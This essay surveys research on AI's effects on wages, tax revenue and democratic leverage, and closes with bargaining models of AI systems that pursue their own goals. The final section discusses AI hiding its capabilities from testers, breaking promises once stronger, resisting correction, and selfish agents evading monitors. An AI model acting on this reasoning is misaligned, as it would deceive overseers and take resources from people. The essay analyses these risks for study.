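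The paper's parameters imply that wages in the baseline AGI scenario eventually settle at about 36% of their starting level, while output grows by 18% a year. Labour's share of income falls from about two-thirds towards zero, whereas in the business-as-usual scenario it declines only slightly. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model, concludes from these large differences between scenarios that policy must be able to adapt as events unfold.

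Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, investment eventually stalls. Wages then peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. If machines also take over research, faster technological progress can raise wages again, even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but don't combine them in one model, so their results don't show which would be larger.

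### Restrepo's economy without bottlenecks

Looking further ahead, Restrepo (2025) assumes in *We Won't be Missed* that a finite amount of computing can do any kind of work and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows. Bottleneck work likely includes producing energy and advancing science, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't expand.

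In this model, computing eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, and comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. If only people repaired power lines, a fixed number of workers would have to serve an ever larger economy, and repairs would become so expensive that somebody would use computing for them. People could still repair lines alongside AI, but they would earn only the value of the computing they save, like the translator who earns $2 an hour.

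Output then grows with computing while wages level off, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If replacing a person took 10¹⁸, the labour of 8 billion people would be worth 8 × 10²⁷. Once the world's computers could perform 10³⁰ operations a second, people would earn less than 1% of all income from their work. (Restrepo puts current capacity at about 10²¹.)

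Workers' share of income can fall without their wages falling. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. If they were lower, workers could produce more by moving to a zone without AI and working as people did before. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for it. Restrepo replies that the total income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but a tenant would gain nothing from higher rents.

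Workers lose most of their wages in Korinek and Suh's model but gain as a group in Restrepo's, largely because the two papers start from different points. Korinek and Suh begin with an economy in which machines already do 61% of tasks, which makes the remaining human work scarce and well paid. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing at all. Even in Korinek and Suh's model, wages after full automation are the same as before any automation. Workers lose everything they gained in between, when machines made their work more valuable.

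Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a similar objection in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo. Workers today would be moving from partial to full automation, so that is the comparison that matters to them, and it is unclear whether they would benefit.

Fortune (2026) reported a more hopeful suggestion from Restrepo's paper, that much of today's work may never be important enough to automate. A waiter might keep his job because society has more urgent uses for computing, such as mastering fusion energy. But in the model he keeps it only because he costs less than the computing that would replace him, so his wage can't rise above the cost of that computing. Restrepo says such work may offer continuity but not rising wages.

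The transition could be gradual if computing is the main limit, since AI would take over tasks slowly and workers would have time to move to others. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can make pay in an entire occupation collapse. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing will grow fast enough for Restrepo's long run to arrive soon. They point out that annual improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar slowed from 48% between 1994 and 2004 to 8% between 2008 and 2013. Those figures are old, and the graphics chips that run AI kept improving for longer, but the objection would apply whenever computing growth slowed. Neither model describes the present, since pay in the American occupations most exposed to AI has hardly changed so far.

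### New work and human service

Past automation gives an obvious reason to doubt the pessimistic models. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the labour of 1.7 million full-time workers. Many people who left farms found jobs in factories and services, as White notes, but there was no other work for the farm horses. Smith adds that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation.

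Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Writing instructions for AI systems, for example, was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If AI can do all of these tasks, employers don't need a person for the new job. Farmhands replaced by tractors could move to city jobs that tractors couldn't do, but an AI system that can replace an office worker may also be able to do the next job she applies for.

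People may still prefer to get some services from other people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues that people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over AI, as Mohseni (2026) recounts in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest and judge. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything.

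Human services could maintain total wages while taking up only a small share of a rich economy. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays $60 of it in wages. If it grows to $2,000 and buyers spend 3% of that on human services, wages still total $60. At 10%, they would total $200. However, if most people have no other income, much of this spending has to come from the owners of computing, so workers' pay would depend on what those owners like to buy.

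Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is strong enough. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacks the human touch, and few parents would. Thompson and colleagues give a better example, sport, where spectators pay to see a person struggle and win. Demand for people is likely to last longest where the person is part of what the customer is buying, but there may not be enough such work for everyone who needs an income. Horses found a similar niche. In 1999, the United States had 5.3 million horses, almost all for recreation. That was about a fifth of the number of farm horses and mules at their peak.

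### Income from ownership and taxes

People could also live on what they own. Economist Robin Hanson, whose view Mohseni summarises, expects them to live on retirement income in a world of far more capable machines, provided everybody keeps to the same laws. Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so it grows richer even as its wages collapse. Real households own very different amounts. A person needs $365,000 invested at 5% a year to receive $50 a day. Someone with no savings gets nothing from the boom and can hardly start saving once her wage has fallen to $16 a day.

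For people without assets, the remaining source of income is redistribution. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. If labour received 1% of all income, a 5% tax on the rest would raise almost five times as much as all wages combined, even without further growth. But a country could raise this money only by taxing the computing or its owners, so one with no data centres, whose citizens held few shares in AI companies, would have little to tax.

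The average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to about 42 in the mid-1940s and then stopped falling. Leontief proposed shortening it again to spread the remaining work among more people, while using taxes and benefits to keep family incomes rising. But a shorter week could not by itself raise an hourly wage of $2.

Governments could instead slow automation down. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, a planner who does this from year 14 onwards keeps wages growing, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. In the long run, workers would therefore do better if the government allowed automation and gave them part of the extra output. Slowing automation does, however, let workers keep earning wages, so they don't have to rely on a later government to pay them.

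### Where people differ from horses

Horses owned no land and no shares in tractor companies, so the gains from replacing them went entirely to farmers, manufacturers and people who bought food. Their owners decided when to buy a tractor and how many foals to breed. The closest thing horses had to a lobby, the Horse Association of America, was an organisation of people, and it argued that tractors were bankrupting farmers.

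Leontief saw the limits of his comparison. He wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. Unlike horses, people can tax computing, reserve some jobs for themselves, buy shares before their wages fall, or decide not to build a technology.

But these advantages are unequal. Workers without savings own almost none of the new machines, so in this respect they are little better off than the horses were. Employers and AI companies decide which technology to use, usually without consulting workers. Workers' votes count as much as anyone else's, but will protect their incomes only if governments still respond to voters whose work and taxes they no longer need.

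## Governments that depend less on their citizens' work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could give governments much less reason to listen to voters, even if no AI system ever rebels or wants power. People would gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, until they could no longer get it back.

### The argument, premise by premise

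According to this argument, governments, markets and cultures have served people fairly well partly because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed people. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, and even a dictator needs police who will obey him. Rulers who wanted productive workers and willing armies therefore had reason to build schools and extend political rights. In the American economy, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so firms mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Culture had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

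The next premise is that AI weakens governments' need for their citizens' work. If AI systems do most of the work, the state will draw most of its revenue from the profits they generate. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons could replace police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems that draft and interpret laws could replace clerks and judges, who use discretion, and could make the law so complex that nobody can use it without AI.

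Competition then discourages companies and governments from limiting their use of AI. A company that insists on human review may lose customers to a faster rival, and a government that keeps people in charge of its army may fear falling behind other states. They are in the same position as the factory owner in *R.U.R.* who goes bankrupt if he alone refuses to buy Robots.

Finally, when people lose influence in one system, they are less able to protect it in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. State support gives people who have lost their wages an income again, but it leaves them dependent on a government that no longer relies on their work.

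Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have less and less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities or defend basic freedoms, which could end in human extinction. The models of falling wages concern only income, so they don't cover relative disempowerment.

The premises about AI and competition are forecasts that depend on AI systems doing far more of the world's work than they do now. The claim about history is easier to test, because some governments already fund themselves with money that doesn't come from their citizens' work.

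### How much revenue comes from work

In fiscal year 2024, the American federal government raised about 35% of its revenue from payroll taxes, which fall on wages, and about half from individual income tax. If two-thirds of that income tax came from pay, taxes on work supplied about 68% of federal revenue. In the European Union, taxes on labour bring in roughly half of all tax revenue.

Replacing a worker with AI can reduce a government's tax revenue even when it makes the economy more productive. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), about a third of what an employer spends on a worker goes to the state in tax, or $20,000 for a worker who costs $60,000 a year. If an AI system does the same job for $10,000, the employer's profit rises by $50,000, and the government collects $10,500 of that at the American corporate tax rate of 21%. The government loses almost half its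 revenue from that job, before counting any tax on dividends or on the AI company. If the extra profit ends up abroad, the government may lose nearly all of that revenue.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models how automation affects government budgets in the 27 countries of the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income from wages to capital, which these countries tax more lightly. If governments expand public services in line with demand, all but two lose more in tax revenue than they save by automating those services. The model leaves out job losses, which would reduce tax revenue further and increase spending on benefits.

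### States that live on oil

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its income from abroad for a resource such as oil, and few people work to produce that income. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, traces the modern use of the term to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 work. The theory is that a government with oil money doesn't need to tax its citizens, so they have less reason to demand a say in government in return. It can also use the money to win over opponents or pay for repression.

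The evidence is strongest for dictatorships. Ross found that no country under authoritarian rule in 1960, or at independence if that came later, had made a successful transition to democracy if it had a high income from oil and gas. He also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

Haber and Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons, and they found no such effect when they followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it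 became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 worth of oil and gas per person.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to give them better terms, and the money went to rulers instead. If AI follows the same pattern, its political effect will depend on whether governments or companies get the profits.

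Experiments and local comparisons help to show whether taxation itself makes people demand more from their government. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studied a large Congolese city where the government had collected almost no property tax. A lottery decided which of 356 neighbourhoods tax collectors would visit. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%, and people in taxed neighbourhoods became about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend town hall meetings or submit evaluations of the government. Most of them had never faced a formal tax before, and the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) points out that the effect may fade as they get used to it.

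Ross describes an experiment in Indonesia that had a similar result. People in a group that focused on taxation monitored officials more closely, while those in a group that focused on windfall revenue did not. In *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, Luis Martinez found that extra local tax revenue in Colombian municipalities improved education, health and water services more than the same amount in oil royalties, although the law earmarked royalties for those services.

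Kubinec and Milner (2022), in *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, tested the other half of the theory, that cheap fuel and low taxes increase support for a government. They surveyed 5,968 Algerians during mass protests against the regime. People who learned about the country's high fuel subsidies and low taxes rated the government's performance more favourably, though this does not mean that they would have stopped protesting.

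### Norway and other exceptions

Norway had parliamentary government by 1884 and gave women the vote in 1913, long before it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it has remained a democracy. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* adds the examples of the United States and Canada, which grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and Venezuela, where oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy.

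These countries fit Ross's conclusion that oil mainly keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies. Its effect on existing democracies is unclear, partly because few have much oil. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, while others find that it can help bring down poorer ones. Windfalls seem to help incumbents in democracies. Five studies of the United States, Brazil and Argentina found that local officials stayed in power longer when their governments received such money. In Brazil, a 10% rise in federal transfers was associated with an increase of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption auditors detected.

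Even the finding about dictatorships may depend heavily on one region. Smith and Waldner argue that particular events in the history of the Middle East and North Africa explain what others took to be a worldwide effect of oil. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020) describes how survivorship could create such a pattern. If oil helped small monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula stay independent, the data include them but leave out similar monarchies without oil that their neighbours absorbed. Oil would then appear to cause monarchy even if it only helped some existing monarchies survive.

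The oil record therefore supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI revenue could entrench dictatorships more than their claim that it could undo established democracies. But Norway is a weaker counterexample to the second claim than it looks. It still taxes its workers heavily, saves much of its oil money in a fund and limits how much the government may spend each year. Norway receives oil money on top of its taxes, whereas AI could take away the wages it taxes. Every oil state also still needs people as police, soldiers and officials, and no government has yet been able to do without both its citizens' taxes and their obedience.

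### Votes without leverage

Citizens would keep the vote even if nobody needed their work. Most pensioners do no paid work and politicians still court them, which is encouraging. But their governments depend on millions of other voters who do work, many of whom expect to draw a pension themselves. Nobody knows how well voters would fare if hardly any of them had work to withhold.

Kuwaitis' right to vote did not protect their elected parliament. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a system between absolute and constitutional monarchy, in which new groups of citizens, and eventually women, gained the vote. In May 2024, the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwait was never a full democracy, so its example is a warning mainly for countries where rulers can already overrule elected representatives.

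*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in their scenario makes matters worse, whereas in the past people have organised, fought back and changed how societies used a technology. Jedlička expects conflict over AI to begin before the most powerful systems exist, because people react to what they think is coming.

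Some of this resistance is already visible. Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers leave its AI features, and consumer advocates in five American states are trying to postpone PJM's next electricity auction. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that welfare payments have not stopped workers displaced by earlier waves of automation from drifting towards populist parties. Such voters apparently want more than money, so they may not quietly accept a comfortable life without influence.

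Jedlička is right that the scenario leaves out much of the expected resistance, but Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might fail because a government with advanced AI could predict protests and shut them down early. An election removes a government only if officials, judges and soldiers accept the result. If AI systems replaced these people, whoever controlled the systems could ignore the result more easily. This makes the automation of police and armies more dangerous to democracy than the loss of tax revenue. Oil states offer no evidence about this danger because their security forces still consist of people.

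### Taxing AI instead of wages

Governments could replace taxes on work with taxes on AI. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the words and parts of words that language models read and write. AI companies already charge many customers by the token. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed a customer $20 for tokens would owe the government $2.

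A token tax would go to the country where the customer is, so Greece could collect it from Greek users of an American model. A higher corporate tax would be easier to avoid, because a company can move its profits or its computers to a country with lower taxes. A token tax would also be steadier than a tax on computing operations. If a company's model came to need half as many operations to produce the same piece of writing, the tax on operations would fall by half, while the token tax would stay the same.

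AI companies would have a reason to report fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check these reports against their own records. If that failed, the authorities would charge a standard rate based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. At present only this last method would work, because nobody has solved the technical problems with the other two. A firm that runs a freely available model on its own computers would escape all three, unless governments also tracked advanced chips.

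The proposal's largest gap is its exemption for business use. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. The firm that replaced its freelance translator with a translation system would therefore pay no token tax, while a student who asked a chatbot for help with an essay would. Such a tax may raise money, but it does little to correct AI's advantage over workers whose wages are taxed, which is one of Irwin and colleagues' reasons for taxing AI.

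Small countries may also struggle to introduce such a tax. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its data protection law. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the American entrepreneur Palmer Luckey's objection that a tax on AI use would make foreign models more attractive and require a system to monitor how people use AI. Applying the tax to foreign models too would weaken the first point, but the second is serious because governments could also use the system's records for surveillance.

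Even a tax that raised enough money would solve only part of the problem. In the oil states, trouble began when governments captured the profits, and a government that captured AI's profits would be closer to their position. A tax on consumers is safer because it still depends on millions of people having money to spend, but that dependence means little if the government gave them the money. People may also hardly notice a tax hidden in the price of a subscription, whereas the Congolese residents who began attending meetings had tax collectors at their doors.

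How the government pays people may therefore matter as much as how it raises the money. A monthly payment that a minister can cut gives the government leverage over those who receive it. Such benefits have proved insecure even in the Gulf monarchies, which scholars of rentier theory had long thought needed generous benefits to stay in power. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes Jim Krane's research on how these monarchies cut subsidies and raised taxes. Shares that citizens owned outright in AI companies would be harder to take away, though a government strong enough to ignore elections could seize them too.

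### Measuring a gradual loss

A fair criticism of the thesis is that it makes few measurable predictions. Kulveit and colleagues don't predict how much influence people will have lost by any given date, and they list the tipping points as a question for research. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, include gradual disempowerment among problems that researchers have not yet formally defined.

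*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to quantify the process. It assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year when they hand work to AI, a figure taken from research on outsourcing and loss of skills, and also tests rates from 3% to 15%. Compounded over ten years, those rates would leave an institution with between 74% and 20% of its original capacity. This range is so wide that the model can only illustrate the thesis, not test it.

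*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The paper shares two of its four authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not truly her own, or acts against her values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. They counted a case as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot, or a user relied on it for moral judgements or for decisions in many parts of life.

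Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, for instance by acting on it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their values, such as by sending a message that Claude wrote and later regretting it. These figures for actual harm are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

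The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse. Claude models assessed the potential for disempowerment on a four-level scale. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level separates moderate from severe.

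These findings bear only indirectly on political power. By this definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is not disempowered, although he has almost no influence over his life. A government could also stop listening to citizens who never use a chatbot. The study covers only consumers, not ministries, armies or companies. Sharma and colleagues suggest that if people with AI assistants outcompete people without them at work, and the assistants distort their users' judgement, those distortions could spread into important decisions. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

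Tracking institutions over many years would provide better evidence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much AI systems spend without supervision, how complex laws become and how much democratic procedures still influence outcomes. The table also includes tax revenue and how much the state needs human obedience.

| Indicator | Would support the thesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
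| Share of government revenue from work | Falls for years while total revenue grows | Stays stable as AI spreads |
| Public money that AI systems spend without human approval | Grows, and officials rarely overrule them | Officials review decisions and often reverse them |
| People whose cooperation the state needs to enforce an order | Fewer, as machines replace police and soldiers | Laws keep people who can refuse in these roles |
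| Laws that citizens can understand without AI | Become rare | Remain the norm |
| Changes in policy after public opinion shifts | Become less frequent | Stay as frequent as before |

A fall in the share of government revenue that comes from work would show that citizens had lost some leverage, but governments might still serve them well. If the thesis is right, policy will then become less responsive to voters, soonest where governments depend least on people's work. Researchers could test this by comparing countries over time, as Andersen and Ross did with oil producers. They would need to record how responsive governments are now, before AI has changed much of the tax base, and to compare established democracies separately from dictatorships.

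## AI systems that pursue aims of their own

AI systems can take a translator's client or raise a household's electricity bill without having aims of their own, and even gradual disempowerment could happen without such aims. AI systems that acted as though they had different goals from people might never revolt, as such machines usually do in fiction, because they could gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. People would not necessarily do well out of that trade, even if it stayed peaceful.

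Mohseni analyses this situation as a bargain between two parties, all people and all AI systems, over scarce resources such as land, energy and materials. He assumes only that AI systems behave as if they pursued goals, and that these can differ from the goals their developers intended; he makes no claim about what goes on inside the systems. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope for a lasting mutualism, the biologists' term for a relationship in which both partners do better together than apart. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, for example, has written that people keep their bargaining power as long as they remain indispensable.

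### When trade is enough

In the model's bargain, the human share is the part of all resources that people end up with, which was 100% before AI. The AI's independence is the fraction of its full output that it could still produce without people's labour, institutions and infrastructure. Its alignment is the weight it gives to people's welfare relative to its own goal. Each side's fallback is what it would get if the two failed to agree. Failure could mean war, but people could also lose land or energy to AI systems that outbid them.

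Mohseni measures people's welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of all resources and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. The curve flattens as people get richer. Before AI, both s and x are 1, so people are as well off as before whenever s times x equals 1. If AI doubles the productivity of resources in human hands, s is 2 and people need half of all resources to be as well off as before.

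An AI with no alignment gives people resources only to get something in return. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and the AI is 40% independent. If it took all 100 units and worked without people, it would produce only as much as it could from 40 units with their help. It therefore gains from any deal that gives people less than 60 units. They need 50, so a split that gives them 55 leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other.

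| AI's independence | Most it would give people | What people need | Can both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 units | 50 units | Yes |
| 40% | 60 units | 50 units | Yes |
| 50% | 50 units | 50 units | No |
| 80% | 20 units | 50 units | No |
| 100% | 0 units | 50 units | No |

Exchange alone can thus leave people better off than before AI only while the AI's independence is below 1 minus the share people need. (If the AI's helpers need a larger share just to keep working, that share counts instead.) Comparative advantage means that people add something to production, but the limit still applies because they have to add more than the share they need.

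The AI's capability does not affect this condition. If an AI gets a thousand times as much out of each unit, both its gain from people's help and its output without them grow a thousandfold. People do benefit when their own resources become more productive. If AI made those resources ten times as productive, people would need only 10 units, and exchange could work until the AI was 90% independent.

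People and an AI may fail to reach a deal that benefits both, even when one exists. In bargaining theory, each side can count on getting what it would have if talks broke down, but has no claim to what it had before. If a breakdown would halve people's welfare from its level before AI, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power would have to offer them only about that half, provided it was enough to keep them working. Both sides would accept this peacefully, and people would be half as well off as if AI had never existed. When Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not forecasts.

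People would also have leverage if they could harm the AI in a breakdown, for instance by cutting off its power. A fully independent AI would leave them their 50 units only if it would lose more than half its full output in a breakdown. Suppose people can do damage equal to 60% of that output today. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and they can still do only the same amount of damage, that share falls to 6%. An arrangement that relied on such threats alone would not be mutualism, because the AI would do better if people didn't exist.

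### How much an independent AI would have to care

A fully independent AI gives up output with every unit of resources it leaves to people, so it will leave them enough only if it gives their welfare enough weight. This required weight, or alignment, rises with the AI's capability. If people need half of all resources, the AI must give up half its output to restore their welfare to its old level of 0.63. An AI that produces 1 per unit of resources will do this only if its alignment is at least 0.44. The minimum rises to 0.89 for an AI that produces 10 per unit and 0.99 for one that produces 100. The exact numbers depend on how one measures the two sides' gains, but on any fixed scale the minimum approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as output grows.

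This result depends on the premise that as an AI becomes more capable, the value it gains from an additional unit of resources grows without limit relative to what people gain from it. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. An AI that only has to keep a city's buses running has little use for more resources once the buses run on time, whereas one that maximises profit can always use more. With insatiable goals, 42% of the combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more. When Mohseni repeated the calculations with goals whose value did not grow with capability, none did.

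Part of the case for insatiable goals comes from instrumental convergence, the argument that resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) objects that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that more resources are useful. That their usefulness keeps growing as the AI becomes more capable is a further assumption, as Mohseni acknowledges.

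Economic growth could also reduce the resources needed to satisfy people. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, the required alignment would level off, at about 0.73 if the two were equal and the AI had all the bargaining power. But people need land, food and energy, and there is a limit to how much technology can reduce those needs.

### What the model assumes about independence

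The conditions on exchange and alignment follow mathematically from Mohseni's definitions. The claim that exchange will eventually fail also requires the AI's independence to grow with its capability, which Mohseni assumes. Mohseni also assumes that more capable AI will bargain from a stronger position, do people more harm in a breakdown and suffer relatively less itself.

AI would be fully independent of people if it could do all human work and robots could build and maintain everything that computing requires, from mines to chip factories. But economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have modelled an economy in which new tasks for people keep appearing, and in such an economy AI might always depend on people. Capability and independence can also grow at different rates. An AI system that proves theorems can't replace a burnt-out electrical transformer, and data centres in the region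 served by the US grid operator PJM are short of power because people can't build power plants fast enough. Rapid improvement in language models is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon manage without people. Progress in robotics and in automating chip factories would be stronger evidence.

Mohseni also drops the simplifying assumption that all people are one party. If an AI can get the same work from any of several similar groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have without a deal, however much the AI needs the work. Only groups that nobody can undercut have leverage. In one calculation, 5% of people control what the AI depends on, such as chips. Even without any alignment, they stay better off than before AI until the AI is about 92% independent. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to be better off when the AI is only 50% independent. The gap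 arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority bargains from a weaker position and would lose more if bargaining broke down.

The same model can describe AI tools that have no goals of their own. In that case, the other party is the people who control the tools, and "alignment" measures how much those people care about everyone else.

Very unequal partnerships do last in nature, which seems to count against the pessimistic conclusion. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have survived inside their hosts for a very long time. But Mohseni points out that the hosts still need them, and that a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring a substitute for one of their functions. Domestic animals survive because people control their breeding, and few people who hope for a lasting partnership with AI have in mind that it would control human reproduction.

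### Promises an AI might not keep

Conflict could also begin before AI becomes independent, because people might stop its development while they still can. Suppose people now get 60 of an output of 100 and an AI gets 40. Further development would double the output, but the stronger AI would then take 160 and leave people 40. People would do better to stop development, even though a split of 70 for people and 130 for the AI would benefit both.

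The AI could promise people the 70, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that commitment problems and failures of information are unusually likely between people and AI. An enforceable agreement would help, and Mohseni expects it to work best if people make it while they still have leverage.

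To stop in time, people also need to know how capable an AI is. If they halt every system that performs too well in tests, a capable system has a reason to perform badly. In Mohseni's model, a system gains from hiding its abilities if it loses less by doing so than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 100 and testers catch 80% of attempts, the system will hide its abilities if it loses less than 20 by doing so. Well-aligned systems can also aim to continue, so people can't infer a system's goals from concealment. Mohseni therefore advises against halting systems based on capability alone.

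### Leaving people alone or trading under law

Matthew Barnett, whose 2024 essay Mohseni discusses, argues more hopefully that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People who care only about consumption need few resources to be satisfied, so an AI with a limited goal would gain little by taking what they have.

Mohseni agrees that people would keep their old position if an AI could get everything it wanted without using anything of theirs. Barnett's argument is weaker where people and the AI want the same things. An AI that bought most of the available land and energy could greatly harm people without being hostile to them.

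People may care about being able to correct an AI as well as about what they consume. Mohseni shows that, in that case, the AI needs some alignment even if its goal is limited. The better the correction works, the more alignment the AI needs to accept it, because correction then threatens more of what the AI is trying to achieve.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also helped devise the A-corp, want to give AI systems rights to make contracts and own property. These rights would let people and AI systems trade repeatedly, to the benefit of both. Suppose an AI system earns 10 a year by trading with people, and could seize 60 by breaking its contracts, after which nobody would deal with it again. Over ten years, trade would earn it 100, so it does better by keeping its contracts.

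Mohseni objects that trade becomes less valuable to an AI as the AI becomes more independent. If trade is worth only 3 a year, ten years of honesty bring in 30, which is less than the AI would gain from the seizure. Salib and Goldstein themselves exclude from their argument the most capable AI systems, which may not need anything from people. Laws that still bound such a system would protect people, but somebody would have to enforce them. If another AI enforced them, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them.

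The proposal is therefore most useful for AI systems that are capable enough to profit from breaking a contract but still need people. It could also shorten the time they need people, because an AI system that owned property could spend its earnings on robots and power plants until it no longer needed human help. Limits on what AI systems may own would slow this down, but would also make honest trade less rewarding for them.

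### Whether competition favours selfish systems

Developers continually copy, modify and retire AI systems, and those that spread fastest may not treat people best. Zador and LeCun saw no reason for AI systems to seek dominance, since the systems never went through natural selection. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that they will go through it. Selection requires only that systems differ, that new ones inherit features from old ones, and that some features help a system spread. AI development meets all three conditions, because companies build on earlier models and copy whatever works best.

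Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI systems, meaning ones that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. He compares an AI agent told never to break the law with one told only to avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected, so it will generally perform better. Firms that insist on the law-abiding agent lose business to firms that don't.

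As the agents prove reliable, people check them less and give them vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and power over staff. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and may produce a new generation in minutes. Hendrycks concludes that careful developers can't solve the problem alone, because other developers' less altruistic systems would outcompete theirs. He suggests designing the systems' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

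Mohseni turns this into a condition on sanctions, which include any loss that a misaligned system suffers, whether monitors confiscate its resources, its developer retires it or its customers leave. Suppose aligned systems leave half of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 80% of the misaligned systems and take 70% of the resources of those they catch, misaligned systems lose 56% on average. They keep 44%, while aligned systems keep 50%, so the misaligned ones die out if systems grow in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch only 60%, misaligned systems keep 58% on average and spread.

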